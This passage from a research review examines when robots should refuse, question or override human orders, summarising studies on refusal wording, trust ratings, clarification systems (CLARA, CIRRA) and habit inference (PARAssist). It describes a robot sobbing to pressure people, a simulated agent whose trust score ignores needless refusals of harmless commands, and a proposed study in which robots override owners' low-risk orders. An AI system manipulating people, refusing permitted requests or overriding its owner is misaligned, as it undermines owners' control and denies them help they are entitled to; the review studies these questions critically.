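A robot's objections can change what people ask for. In another experiment, Briggs and Scheutz had people order a robot to knock down a tower it had just built. When the robot complied without comment, everyone gave the order. When it protested and finally made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. Nothing of value was at stake, so the protest put emotional pressure on people without giving them any information about their own interests. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots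 should say 'no'*, argue that the wording of a refusal matters and review what should guide it.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people to rate robots in ten written scenarios, each with a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than its rated limit. The robot either obeys, refuses because someone could get hurt, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. Each person saw one of the three responses to each scenario.

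| Response to an unsafe order | Mean trust (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Obeys | 2.84 |
| Refuses, expressing concern about harm | 6.11 |
| Refuses and offers a safer alternative | 6.20 |

People rated offering an alternative as the safest response and expressing concern as the most empathetic. The gap in ratings between obeying and refusing is very large, but participants knew from the text that the order was dangerous. An owner whose robot refuses a safe order might react differently. The participants were also young (mean age 22), and most lived in Ukraine.

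Kuzmenko and Shvai built a simulation in which software agents could obey, refuse in four ways, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. An agent that always obeyed caused harm on 70% of risky orders, while four trained agents caused harm on 1.3% to 1.9%. The trained agents' rates rose to between 8.3% and 11.4% when the simulated people were unfamiliar and the estimates of risk were noisier. When one trained agent could not ask questions or propose alternatives, its rate under ordinary conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%.

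The simulation is less informative about needless refusals. Its trust score rises when the robot explains itself and falls when it causes harm, but the formula has no term for refusing a harmless command. In one comparison, a rule that refused whenever estimated risk passed a threshold made about 11 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A trained agent made 19, 78% of them justified, yet its trust score was 0.98, compared with 0.26 for the rule. Real owners would probably mind refusals more than the simulated owners do.

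### Orders that leave something out

More often, an order is harmless but incomplete. A person who says "Clean the desk" hasn't said where the books should go. A robot can ask, offer a choice or guess from what it knows about the person.

*CLARA* (Bekris, Glytsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a photograph and a vague request. A chatbot asks the person where objects should go until it judges that it has enough detail. Its questions are about the desired result, not feature weights. The system then generates a picture of the finished room, which the person can correct before anything moves.

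Six people tried CLARA on three household scenes and compared it with Gemini 2.0, which produced a picture without asking questions. They rated CLARA's pictures 2.90 out of 5 for matching their intention, and Gemini's 1.40. Gemini's rating rose to 2.97 when it drew from the answers CLARA had collected, so the gain came from the questions rather than better drawing. Even so, 2.90 is slightly below the middle of the scale. The work dates from early 2025, and no robot carried out the plans.

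*CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) deals with orders that arrive while a robot is busy with another job. If the new order doesn't determine one action and one location, CIRRA asks a question and offers a short list of options the robot could carry out, rather than filling in the missing detail itself. Once the order is clear, the system interrupts the current job, adds the new steps to it or postpones them, without reordering the steps already planned.

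On 120 written episodes, CIRRA chose the same response as the researchers 74.2% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the best method that rewrote the robot's plan. With a larger language model, it reached 91.6%. Most of its errors led to an unnecessary question, which usually does less harm than a wrong action. On a real humanoid robot, it averaged 95.6% over 125 trials. However, the correct answers followed the researchers' own rules for when to interrupt, combine or wait, and no users judged whether those rules suited them.

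PARAssist (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) comes closest to the inferring robot. It tracks which tasks a person does alone and which they hand to the robot. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 physical and mental demands, such as reaching overhead, bending down and remembering things. Logistic regression then estimates the probability that the person wants help with a new task. The system multiplies this probability by a score for how relevant the task is at the moment and suggests the tasks with the highest products. A task with relevance 0.9 and probability 0.3 scores 0.27, so it ranks below one with relevance 0.6 and probability 0.8, which scores 0.48.

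In the tests, somebody opened a washing machine and said "help me with the laundry". If the person had previously asked for help only with things on high shelves, PARAssist most often suggested taking down a piece of clothing from the top of the dryer. If the person had avoided bending, it suggested picking up a sock from the floor. In 29 of 30 trials, at least one of its top two suggestions was useful and fit the person's habits. The suggestions took about a minute to generate. With less computation they took 20 to 24 seconds, but the number of trials with such a suggestion fell to 25.

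Like other feature sets, the 15 demands can't represent every preference. None of them captures, for example, that someone enjoys hanging up shirts or doesn't want a robot to handle their underwear. PARAssist limits the harm from these gaps by suggesting tasks and letting the person choose.

| System | How it handles a gap in the order | Who judged the result | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARA | Asks questions, then shows a picture | Six users | 2.90 out of 5 for matching their intention, against 1.40 without questions |
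| CIRRA | Offers options | No users; comparison with the researchers' answers | 74.2% agreement in text, 95.6% on a robot |
| PARAssist | Infers from habits, then suggests tasks | The research team | A suitable suggestion in 29 of 30 trials |

Only CLARA's figures come from people judging whether a system had understood them, and just six people did this, so the table can't show whether asking or inferring works better. The methods may also suit different people. Someone with limited mobility might welcome a robot that has learned when to offer help, while someone rearranging a desk may have no habits for a robot to learn from.

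### Whether the guesses are right in the long run

The tests of instruction following measure whether a robot carries out an order as worded. The refusal ratings measure how people react to a robot that declines an obviously dangerous order. CIRRA and PARAssist were tested on whether they matched answers that researchers considered correct. None of these tests measures the autonomy advantage over a long series of orders. Aliasghari and Nejat leave a comparison with users' actual intentions to future work.

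An inferring robot's overrides can become much more reliable as it receives more orders, as in the speed-or-spills example. A test that ends after one order can't show whether a real robot's mistakes become rarer in this way or continue for as long as the person owns the robot, as with a missing feature.

A better test would leave robots in homes for months and record every order the robot would override by default. The robot would override a random half of the low-risk ones and obey the rest, and owners would later rate their satisfaction with each result. Researchers would need the obeyed half to estimate what owners would have gained or lost if the robot had obeyed the other orders too. Owners would probably still underrate some good overrides, because they would remember that the robot took a detour but not that the detour prevented a spill.
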